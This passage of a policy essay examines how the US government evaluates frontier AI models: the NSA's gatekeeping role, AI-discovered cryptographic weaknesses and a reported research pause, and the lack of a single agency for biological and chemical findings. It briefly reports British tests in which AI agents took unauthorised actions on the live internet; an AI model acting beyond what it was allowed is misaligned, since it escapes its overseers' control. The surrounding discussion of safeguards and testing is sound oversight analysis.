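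These are good reasons for the NSA to run classified tests, but much weaker reasons to give its director the final decision, and they have little to do with CAISI's unclassified reports. CAISI's agreements already allowed for classified testing, and CAISI could already bring in the NSA's experts through the TRAINS taskforce. The administration could have written the NSA's role into that arrangement and kept the public reports.

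The NSA also has an interest in using the models it assesses. According to a New York Times report that DiMolfetta cited, it is experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This interest gives the agency reason to label models generously, since the label can bring it a month's early access. It also gives the agency some reason to keep quiet about a flaw it could use abroad. No public evidence shows that it has done either, but outsiders have no way to check.

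Hickok mainly objects to that lack of a record. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. She predicted that freedom-of-information requests wouldn't reach the criteria or the results, and the October refusal also covered the procedure. On 4 August, while the White House was briefing companies in private, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to Nextgov. The British institute also works closely with intelligence agencies, so a government can evidently do that and still publish test results.

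Fatima Faisal Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, welcomed the early access that the order gives national security agencies, but criticised the clearinghouse for having no built-in way to exchange information with allies. She noted that America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were already building their own evaluation and incident-sharing systems. For those countries the NSA may be a better channel than CAISI, because it has shared secrets with their agencies for decades. Relying on the NSA is harder for the European Union, which regulates these models but has no equivalent agency, and for foreign companies that want to know whether an American model is safe to buy. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, and Commerce officials gave a similar warning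 in the spring.

### Proposed remedies and the administration's reasons

The most detailed proposals for fixing this process came in October, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu for the Federation of American Scientists. She objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise could catch a mistake. She proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure facilities and know the agencies involved, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

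This would probably catch technical errors. It would do less to reduce the concentration of authority, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and is a major source of their income. A laboratory might hesitate to tell its sponsor that a benchmark is badly designed. Having the assessors review every model would also use up some of the 30 days, so it seems better to have them check the benchmark in advance instead.

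Under Liu's second, simpler proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A company that runs a power grid could then see whether it qualified and apply, without anyone revealing the benchmark or the names of existing partners. An adversary would probably gain little from seeing the criteria.

The administration has mostly defended its approach by arguing against regulation. Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours. He preferred a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which officials and companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems. He has a point about speed. Developers were releasing models with Mythos-like abilities every few weeks by then, and a formal rule can take most of a year to write. This supports keeping the framework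 voluntary and easy to change, but the framework is seven pages long, and the White House could publish a new version as often as it liked.

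## What happened when AI companies reported cryptographic discoveries to the NSA

In the summer of 2026, while officials were working out the voluntary framework, AI companies privately told the NSA that their unreleased models were making progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The public did not learn of this until December.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers use public-key cryptography to check the bank's identity and agree on a secret key. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that nobody has publicly shown how to solve in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could solve them, so NIST has approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. Most of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In June 2026, the president ordered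 federal agencies to move certain high-value systems to the new methods by 2030 or 2031, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. The same algorithm may be used in browsers, payment systems and satellites, so no single company can issue a patch, and replacing the algorithm everywhere takes years.

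### Published results and secret ones

Anthropic published some of its cryptographic work on 28 July 2026 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

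In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the timing because the world was replacing its public-key algorithms, which he thought made this the best moment to find out which of the new ones were weak. Green also explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that some attacks are much easier to check than others. Anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers the key. But a subtle speed-up like the AES result needs a proof, and even if a computer checks the proof, a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly.

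On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography that included a theoretical attack found by unreleased models. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers considered the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, warned that people were confusing these papers with the findings companies had privately reported to the government. The companies say the two are unrelated. The lattice papers concern the mathematics behind the new cryptographic standards, while the secret findings concern some of the older cryptography those standards are meant to replace.

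### From private reports to a public warning

Most of the reported detail about the months before December comes from unnamed sources in two stories published on 6 December. One is *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a column by Axios co-founder VandeHei (2026). The other is a Reuters report, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

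| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress | Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA confirm that companies reported discoveries to the government; the date and CAISI's part come from unnamed sources |
| October and November | The companies pause cryptographic research at the NSA's request | Unnamed sources |
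| 2 December | The NSA tells operators of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography | Official |
| 3 December | NIST tells organisations to do the same | Official |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | Official |
| 6 December | News reports describe proposed NSA rules and say that the administration has held back several models | Unnamed sources |

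On 2 December the NSA (2026) wrote that the companies' discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat". But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because a migration that takes years has to start well before the danger arrives. Still, hardly anyone outside the government could tell how serious the problem was. Eight large technology companies backed the call to move faster, and a cryptographer said that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026). The price of Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

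The NIST (2026) statement appeared early the next evening. It named no algorithms, although banks and hospitals might have expected NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, to tell them what to replace first. NIST said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and was confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian took that research to be the published lattice papers. CAISI, which is part of NIST, had apparently known about the secret findings for months. It isn't clear whether CAISI had told NIST's cryptographers, or whether they knew and could not say so.

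Outsiders tried to work out the secret from the official advice. The NSA had told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers sometimes use that word for an attack that is faster than it should be but still impractical. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this.

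In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly" told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't check how prompt they were. Both said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also planned to replace their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027, a step that had previously been several years away.

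The White House promoted the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who stressed cooperation between companies and government. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that "bank accounts are not being drained" (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

### What the unnamed sources add

The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to stop, and it was unclear whether all of them did. Geo News's sources said all three had. One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October, although the company published its lattice papers at the end of November. The pause may have covered only attacks on cryptography in use, or the papers may already have been finished.

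Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming on the record that the government controlled AI companies' work on encryption. He said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because the government had a strong interest in it, and that officials were right to decide how companies did this work and who saw the results.

The NSA is also considering rules for future research, according to the Reuters sources. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions.

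VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or say when this happened or under what law. Executive Order 14409 gives officials no such power, so they would have had to rely on persuasion or on another law, such as export controls. His account has too little detail to treat as more than a lead.

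VandeHei approved of the arrangement and wrote that only the NSA has the skill and staff to red-team the best models and handle an encryption crisis. This is plausible for an encryption crisis but seems too strong for red-teaming, since CAISI also tests leading models.

### An agency that breaks codes and protects them

A weakness in a common algorithm could help the NSA read foreign governments' messages as long as they keep using the algorithm. Telling everyone to replace it protects American systems but gradually ends that opportunity.

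IBM faced a similar situation in the 1970s, when its researchers discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. They made their cipher resistant to it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret to preserve the country's advantage in cryptography. Academic researchers found and published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 what had happened. The secrecy left people who relied on weaker ciphers without a warning for some 16 years, though users of the American standard were protected throughout.

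The NSA's later record is mixed. It reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its attack tool. In 2017 North Korean hackers used that tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in British hospitals. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates, although it would have been valuable to spies.

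The 2026 warning is fairly good evidence that the NSA did not simply want to hoard the companies' discoveries. According to VandeHei, the agency issued it sooner than the companies expected, and it did so on its website, where foreign ministries could also read it. But the warning left out which algorithms were affected and how badly, so slow-moving organisations may remain exposed for years. Soghoian asked whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which the companies say "have always existed". Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If the agency did know, the reports would have given it a new reason to warn the public, because a weakness that a company's model can find is unlikely to stay secret for long.

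### Whether the equities process covers such a discovery

The government uses the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence or police work. The White House published the current charter for the process in November 2017. An agency that learns of a qualifying flaw submits it to a review board chaired by National Security Council staff, with the NSA as secretariat. The other members, who include the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments and the CIA, have five working days to say whether the flaw affects their interests. The board tries to reach agreement and votes if it can't. If it keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year.

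The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, even if a company found it first. The charter also requires anyone in government who finds a flaw in an NSA-approved cryptographic function to report it to the NSA, which then submits it to the board. A mathematical weakness in an algorithm that people use therefore probably qualifies.

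There are three complications. First, the charter lets agreements with private companies restrict what the government may disclose, so the board's choice could be limited from the start if Anthropic or OpenAI shared details on condition that officials keep them secret. Second, the process deals with particular flaws, so it fits "this elliptic curve is weak" much better than "this model is good at finding weak curves". Third, disclosure normally means telling the vendor so that it can write a patch, but an algorithm has no vendor. The nearest equivalent is a standards body such as NIST.

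The process binds only the government. However the board voted, it couldn't stop a company from publishing its own discovery or make the company explain its methods. No agency has said publicly whether the board considered the 2026 findings. Soghoian thinks the process was built to weigh secrecy against safety but that "the scales are tilted".

### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The NSA had tried to influence outsiders' research before. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, and the next year three researchers at MIT devised RSA. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to an engineers' professional society to warn that publishing such work might break weapons export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. MIT stopped distributing the RSA paper while it took legal advice, and later resumed. At a conference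 that October, Hellman presented his students' results himself because a university lawyer thought the students would be harder to defend.

In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to restrain private researchers' cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

Patent law gave the government a firmer basis for control. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an agency can have the Patent Office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention, and an applicant who disobeys can be imprisoned for up to two years. In the spring of 1978, the office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order within two months and Nicolai's within about six.

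In its 1980 report, the House Committee on Government Operations found few checks on this power. The law required only an agency head's opinion that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", and defence agencies had delegated the decision to lower-ranking officials. Their patent board had requested over 41,000 secrecy orders in 40 years, and no court had reviewed whether one was appropriate. Inventors could ask for compensation, but only 29 had filed claims with the Defense Department since 1945. The committee also thought the system disadvantaged inventors outside the defence community, whom the patent board called "John Does". These inventors could publish without patent protection, or apply for a patent and risk a secrecy order.

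President Carter's 1978 order on classification gave private researchers more protection by barring officials from classifying the results of private research that used no secrets, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in them. But the order expressly left the Invention Secrecy Act alone, so the government could still impose a secrecy order on an inventor's cipher that it could not classify.

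Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted the government to have broader power than secrecy orders on patents. In a January 1979 speech, he argued that unrestricted publication could harm both the agency's code-breaking and its protection of government communications, and that the government might need a limited legal power over the most sensitive cryptographic information. According to James Bamford's history of the NSA, *The Puzzle Palace* (1982), Inman had also suggested authority like the Energy Department's over atomic research, but Congress never granted it.

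The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then convened a study group that included the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review, but in February 1981 it recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research. Some cryptographers sent in papers, but many didn't.

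Voluntary review was much milder than the pause the NSA reportedly asked for in 2026. A cryptographer in 1981 could hear the NSA's objection to a finished paper and then decide what to do, whereas a pause stops the work before anyone knows what it would have found. Academic cryptographers could also refuse more easily than three companies that sell to the government and need its goodwill.

### Why the pause depends on consent

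The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons information secret from its creation, but no American statute does the same for cryptography. The closest criminal law, section 798 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, punishes anyone, even someone who never held a clearance, who knowingly discloses certain information about codes and communications intelligence. But it protects only information the government has already classified, so it doesn't apply to a mathematician who finds a weakness in a public algorithm without using government secrets.

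The NSA can do little with the Invention Secrecy Act here, because a company that finds an attack has hardly any reason to patent it. Export controls are a more serious possibility. They restrict sending some technology abroad or sharing it with foreign employees, though research intended for publication is largely exempt. In the 1990s, the government used export law against strong encryption software. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the limits on publishing source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided it.

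So the 2026 pause appears to depend on the companies' consent. Nobody has produced an order requiring it, and Reuters described it as a request. But the companies may not have felt free to refuse, because Commerce had already used export controls against Anthropic in June, and officials decide which companies receive government contracts.

The proposed clearances come with non-disclosure agreements, so they could turn this voluntary arrangement into a legal duty. Officials can then classify the researcher's findings if the company does the work for the government or the government gains control over the results in some other way. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work. AI companies employ many foreign experts, so they would have to ask for exemptions or give the research to Americans. None of this would bind a university mathematician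 who had made no agreement with the government and used a model from another country.

### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She supports careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, even though they had reportedly paused their own research at the NSA's request. They added that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Soghoian made the same case to Reuters, saying there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

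The case for restriction is strongest for detailed methods of attacking cryptography already in use. Many devices can't easily change their algorithms, and some would need new hardware. The NSA pointed out that spies are also storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A patch can't protect messages that have already been copied. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work, a risk a company avoids if it never develops the attack.

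However, secrecy probably can't last until the migration is finished. One of the Reuters sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Those estimates are for general ability and may be wrong for cryptography. But even a one-year lead would end well before federal agencies' 2030 and 2031 deadlines.

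Pausing all cryptanalysis would also stop the research that tests post-quantum replacements for today's algorithms. Anthropic's attack weakened HAWK while it was still a proposal, when it was easier to drop or repair. If the NSA wants to limit the most dangerous work, it could ask companies to hold back new attacks on deployed algorithms while they keep testing post-quantum ones. A new mathematical technique may work on both, so the two can't always be separated. Companies could decide case by case and report the difficult cases.

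Soghoian wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST speak publicly for it instead of the NSA. Using NIST would help with trust, since many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, and NIST already writes the standards that civilian organisations follow. NIST could tell those organisations which algorithms to replace first without publishing the attacks. Attackers would learn where to look, but they already have a good idea from the NSA's list of methods to remove.

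## Why biological and chemical findings have no single recipient

Five federal departments know something about biological or chemical weapons, but none of them is in charge of judging how AI models could help people make or use them. A company whose model can coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus therefore has a harder time deciding whom to tell than the companies that found weaknesses in encryption, which knew that the NSA would want to hear about them.

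In a 2022 journal article, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described taking a model built to design safe drugs and rewarding it for toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted would be deadlier. The scientists made none of them. The remedies they suggested included a hotline to the authorities. A company with a similar finding in 2026 would still have to choose a recipient from the list below.

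### Five departments and what they lack

| Body | What it could do with a finding | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (health department) | Check whether the national stockpile has a suitable vaccine, drug or antidote, and pay for new ones | Any public role in testing AI models |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, CDC (health department) | Look for unusual outbreaks, warn doctors, and inspect laboratories that hold dangerous germs | Authority over AI developers; it knows more about disease than about weapons |
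| National Institutes of Health, NIH (health department) | Find scientists who can judge a model's advice | Much capacity for secret tests, since most of its research is open |
| Homeland Security | Compare the finding with intelligence on who wants such weapons | A single office for the whole job |
| DOE's national laboratories | Test models on classified computers, with biologists and chemists on site | Regular contact with hospitals |
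| Pentagon | Judge advice on nerve agents and weaponised germs, which its laboratories study for defence | A civilian role; secret military work on germs also alarms other countries |
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Test several companies' models and tell the developers what to fix | Its own biological laboratory, and much money |

Suppose a tester finds that a model gives beginners unusually good advice on rescuing a failed virus culture. CAISI can repeat the test and try rival models, but it needs a laboratory to check whether the advice works, and Homeland Security or an intelligence agency to assess whether anyone hostile is trying to grow that virus. If the answers are alarming, the officials who buy vaccines also need to know. Any of these bodies could take the report and begin work, but no public rule seems to require it to contact the others. If the tester also knows of a person who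 seems to be planning an attack, the FBI needs to be told too.

CAISI partly makes up for its small size by paying outside researchers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, had a research contract with CAISI and briefed its staff, according to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Pannu (2025) recommended that Congress give CAISI more resources and the authority to decide which few biological AI models pose risks to society.

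Part of the difficulty is that Congress doesn't oversee or fund "biological threats" as a distinct concern (Mauroni, *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*). A department that wanted to become the main recipient of these findings would therefore have no obvious committee to ask for funding.

### The roadmap and the pilot project

The White House tried to organise classified biological and chemical tests of AI models in section 3.3(g) of its 2024 memorandum, and divided the work among three bodies. DOE, Homeland Security and CAISI's predecessor had 210 days, until 22 May 2025, to consult the Pentagon and write a roadmap for testing whether models could help with attacks. DOE had until 21 July to set up a pilot project with the experts, equipment and buildings to run such tests. Homeland Security was to say whether a proposed test was feasible, explain the results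 and advise other agencies on reducing the risk.

The same memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to build working cyber tests and gave the biological agencies almost twice as long just to write a plan. None of the three agencies was in the lead. The health department had no named part in the secret tests, although it would have to deal with the victims of an attack. It was one of the agencies told to support defensive uses of AI, such as software for screening DNA orders.

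There is a fairly good reason for the slower pace. Nuclear and cyber testers can compare a model's answers with real weapon designs and attacks. But the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, so no agency has a current American weapon for comparison. Biological testers would have to rely on old records, intelligence about other countries and laboratory work.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or produce germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. Testing a model by asking it how to make a virus more contagious, and having an expert read the answer, is probably lawful because the purpose is protective. Making the virus in a laboratory to check the answer would be much harder to defend, and a foreign government that learned of either test might not believe that it was protective. A separate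 treaty that bans developing chemical weapons raises a similar problem.

Around 2000, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, bought commercial equipment and built a small germ-production plant in Nevada to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The plant, which made only harmless bacteria, was in effect an uplift test without AI. The CIA separately built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without any germs. When the *New York Times* revealed the projects in September 2001, officials said they were defensive, but some arms-control experts thought the bomblet violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

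The memorandum therefore told the agencies to consider "proper safeguards" so that nobody would misconstrue the tests as "offensive capability development", but left the choice of safeguards to them. Testers could use harmless stand-ins for dangerous germs, get a treaty lawyer's approval for each experiment, and tell other members of the convention that the programme exists. Disclosure would probably help most, because a secret programme looks offensive when it leaks.

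There is no public sign that the agencies finished the roadmap or that DOE opened the pilot, though either could exist in secret. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense still called for secure infrastructure to test the most sensitive capabilities in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026), which suggests that the pilot, if it exists, is not enough.

### What replaced the memorandum

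President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, and the public text of the new one does not include biological and chemical testing. The new memorandum is not addressed to the health secretary or the commerce secretary. The executive order of the same month sets a threshold only for hacking, so the main remaining policy is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. It gives CAISI the lead in testing leading models for national security risks, including biological and chemical ones, with help from agencies that know the subject.

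The Center for Health Security advised CAISI to focus on dangers that could cause a pandemic, because testing for every kind of biological harm would cost too much and draw attention to lesser risks. That focus is sensible for such a small office, but it would leave most toxins and nearly all chemical weapons to somebody else.

In May 2025 the president ordered officials to replace the government's framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA within 90 days. They had not done so by July 2026, according to Legis1, summarising the Congressional Research Service. This affects what a recipient can do with a finding, since DNA firms are among those that most need a biological warning. A month later the administration was reviving biosecurity work after cuts to the departments involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI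 threats*.

### Biology has no born-secret rule

Ordinary classification doesn't cover purely private work, so a microbiologist who works out at home how to make a virus spread more easily has produced nothing secret, whereas an engineer's private design for a nuclear bomb may be secret from its creation. Executive Order 13526 also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

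Federally funded research has further protection. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. President Reagan mostly sided with the universities in September 1985, when he issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Its policy is that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, which excludes industrial development and proprietary research. An agency that thinks a project needs secrecy must classify it, and can impose a lesser restriction only if a statute allows it. The Bush administration confirmed the policy in November 2001, weeks after someone sent anthrax to journalists and senators.

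NSDD-189 doesn't cover tests that an AI company funds with its own money. It has affected AI mainly indirectly, by helping to keep public much of the biology that models learn from.

The policy faced a hard test in 2011, after two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board couldn't require this because the research wasn't classified. Officials then looked for a way to send the full papers to people who needed them, such as scientists monitoring wild viruses for the same mutations, but found no practical one, partly because so many of those people were abroad. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers,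 and both journals published them within months.

### Whether a born-secret rule would suit biology

The best argument for a born-secret rule in biology is that lack of information is a larger part of the obstacle to making a biological weapon than a nuclear one. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, writes that a person with a protocol for a pathogen still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI has not yet removed those barriers. But these are much easier to obtain than plutonium, so secrecy would do more good in biology than in nuclear weapons. A born-secret rule would also apply to private laboratories and AI companies, which ordinary classification mostly doesn't cover.

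A law that covered "all data" on designing or making biological weapons would also cover a great deal of medicine. Botulinum toxin, for example, which several countries studied as a weapon, is now a treatment for migraine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which a customer used Claude to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The project would identify a gene that the virus uses to shut down its host's defences, and confirm that the virus is weaker without it. That finding would interest both someone designing a vaccine and someone who wanted to keep the gene or move it into another virus.

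Much of the information is also already public. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons, as saying that biological data is "freely out there and open" because people produce it for discovery and to save lives. Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, when no other country had a bomb, but virologists publish all over the world. An American secrecy rule for biology would therefore mostly restrict Americans.

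A still bigger objection is that many people need the information for defence. A laboratory can't test for an altered virus without knowing what to look for, and a firm can't refuse to make a dangerous stretch of DNA that it can't recognise, whereas hospitals can treat people injured by a bomb without understanding its design. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) propose deterring biological attacks largely through detection, attribution, medical response and stronger supply chains. That would involve thousands of people without clearances, many of them in other countries.

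Secrecy would also cause diplomatic trouble. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to exchange information about their biological work every year and to encourage scientists to publish. A country that made large parts of biology secret by law would look as if it were hiding something. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

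Guerra prefers tiered access, in which anyone can use most data but only legitimate scientists can use the data most open to misuse. Anthropic similarly thinks it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to customers whose identity and institution it has checked. Congress has also made it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, intending that they use it for a violent federal crime, so the worst conduct is illegal even without a secrecy rule.

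Congress could instead write a narrow born-secret rule, perhaps covering only step-by-step methods for making a known pathogen more contagious. Such a rule would do far less harm than a copy of the nuclear law. But it would have covered the H5N1 papers, and officials in 2012 couldn't find a way to get even those to the people who needed them.

### What developers tell the government

Leading developers have said they will involve the government when a model becomes biologically dangerous, but their commitments don't specify which agency they will tell. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's basic protections. In May 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.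 The model's system card reported that the American and British AI institutes had both tested it before release. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework similarly says the company aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical threshold and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology. Before the release, it said it was working with CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and DOE's Los Alamos laboratory. The British institute tested the biological safeguards on that model and on GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In the joint work OpenAI described that September, CAISI had concentrated on the security of agents. At least by that account, the British government did more of the biological checking than the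 American government.

None of these commitments mentions the health department, so an official who stocks antidotes has no reason to expect to hear about a finding, even though CAISI can pass a report on. A company may reasonably want to leave its choice of agency open while the federal government is being reorganised.

Anthropic's tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models couldn't meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research. By 2026 it could no longer say this of its newest models, which is why it put biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It also began to find evidence in how people used its models. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants looked like civilians, but they planned to do the work at a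 military institute. The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic also told other AI companies and "government authorities", which it did not name.

People who read the evidence disagreed about what it meant. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, saw "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Anthropic wrote that the people involved were working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm. A virologist could say how dangerous the planned mutations were but probably not whether the institute belonged to a weapons programme, while an intelligence agency might know about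 the institute but misjudge the mutations. This seems to be the best argument for sending a biological finding to two bodies at once.

Sending every finding would not work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Somebody has to decide which ones are worth reporting, and at present the company does. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), but Panjabi notes that it still leaves companies largely responsible for judging when a risk is serious enough to act.

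Panjabi wants officials to agree in advance on what would count as an alarm and how they would respond. In 2023, when H5N1 killed a girl in Cambodia, he advised against briefing President Biden immediately, because his team had already decided to wait for evidence of sustained spread between people. For AI, one of his triggers is evidence that someone without advanced training has used a model to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. Another is an order to a DNA firm for a dangerous AI-designed sequence. Both are better signals than a model's score on a biology exam, because they show someone getting closer to a real pathogen. But CAISI might hear of the first and a DNA firm of the second, so one office would also need to collect reports of both.

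### The case for a new channel

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman 2026), a July article in War on the Rocks, argues that no single office exists to receive biological and chemical findings. Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, writes that cyber attacks are common and fairly predictable, so companies and agencies have built organisations to exchange warnings, at least unclassified ones. Biological attacks are so rare that nobody has had to build an equivalent. The government's information about who wants such weapons is highly classified, and the companies can't see it.

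Specialists also have few examples to work from. The Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore, a DOE laboratory, reported after a workshop that the near absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation", since the technical barriers seem low. Participants had a clearer sense of the risk than of any existing threat. An agency with the same limited knowledge of threats can't easily tell a company which customers to worry about.

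Hersman also thinks the law discourages reporting. Export controls restrict the sharing of information that could help someone make weapons. A laboratory that passes on a controlled finding could be fined or prosecuted, so saying nothing is safer. This argument is persuasive for warnings to a rival company with foreign staff or to Britain's institute, but weaker for reports to a US agency, which usually aren't exports. A company's lawyers may still hesitate over those reports.

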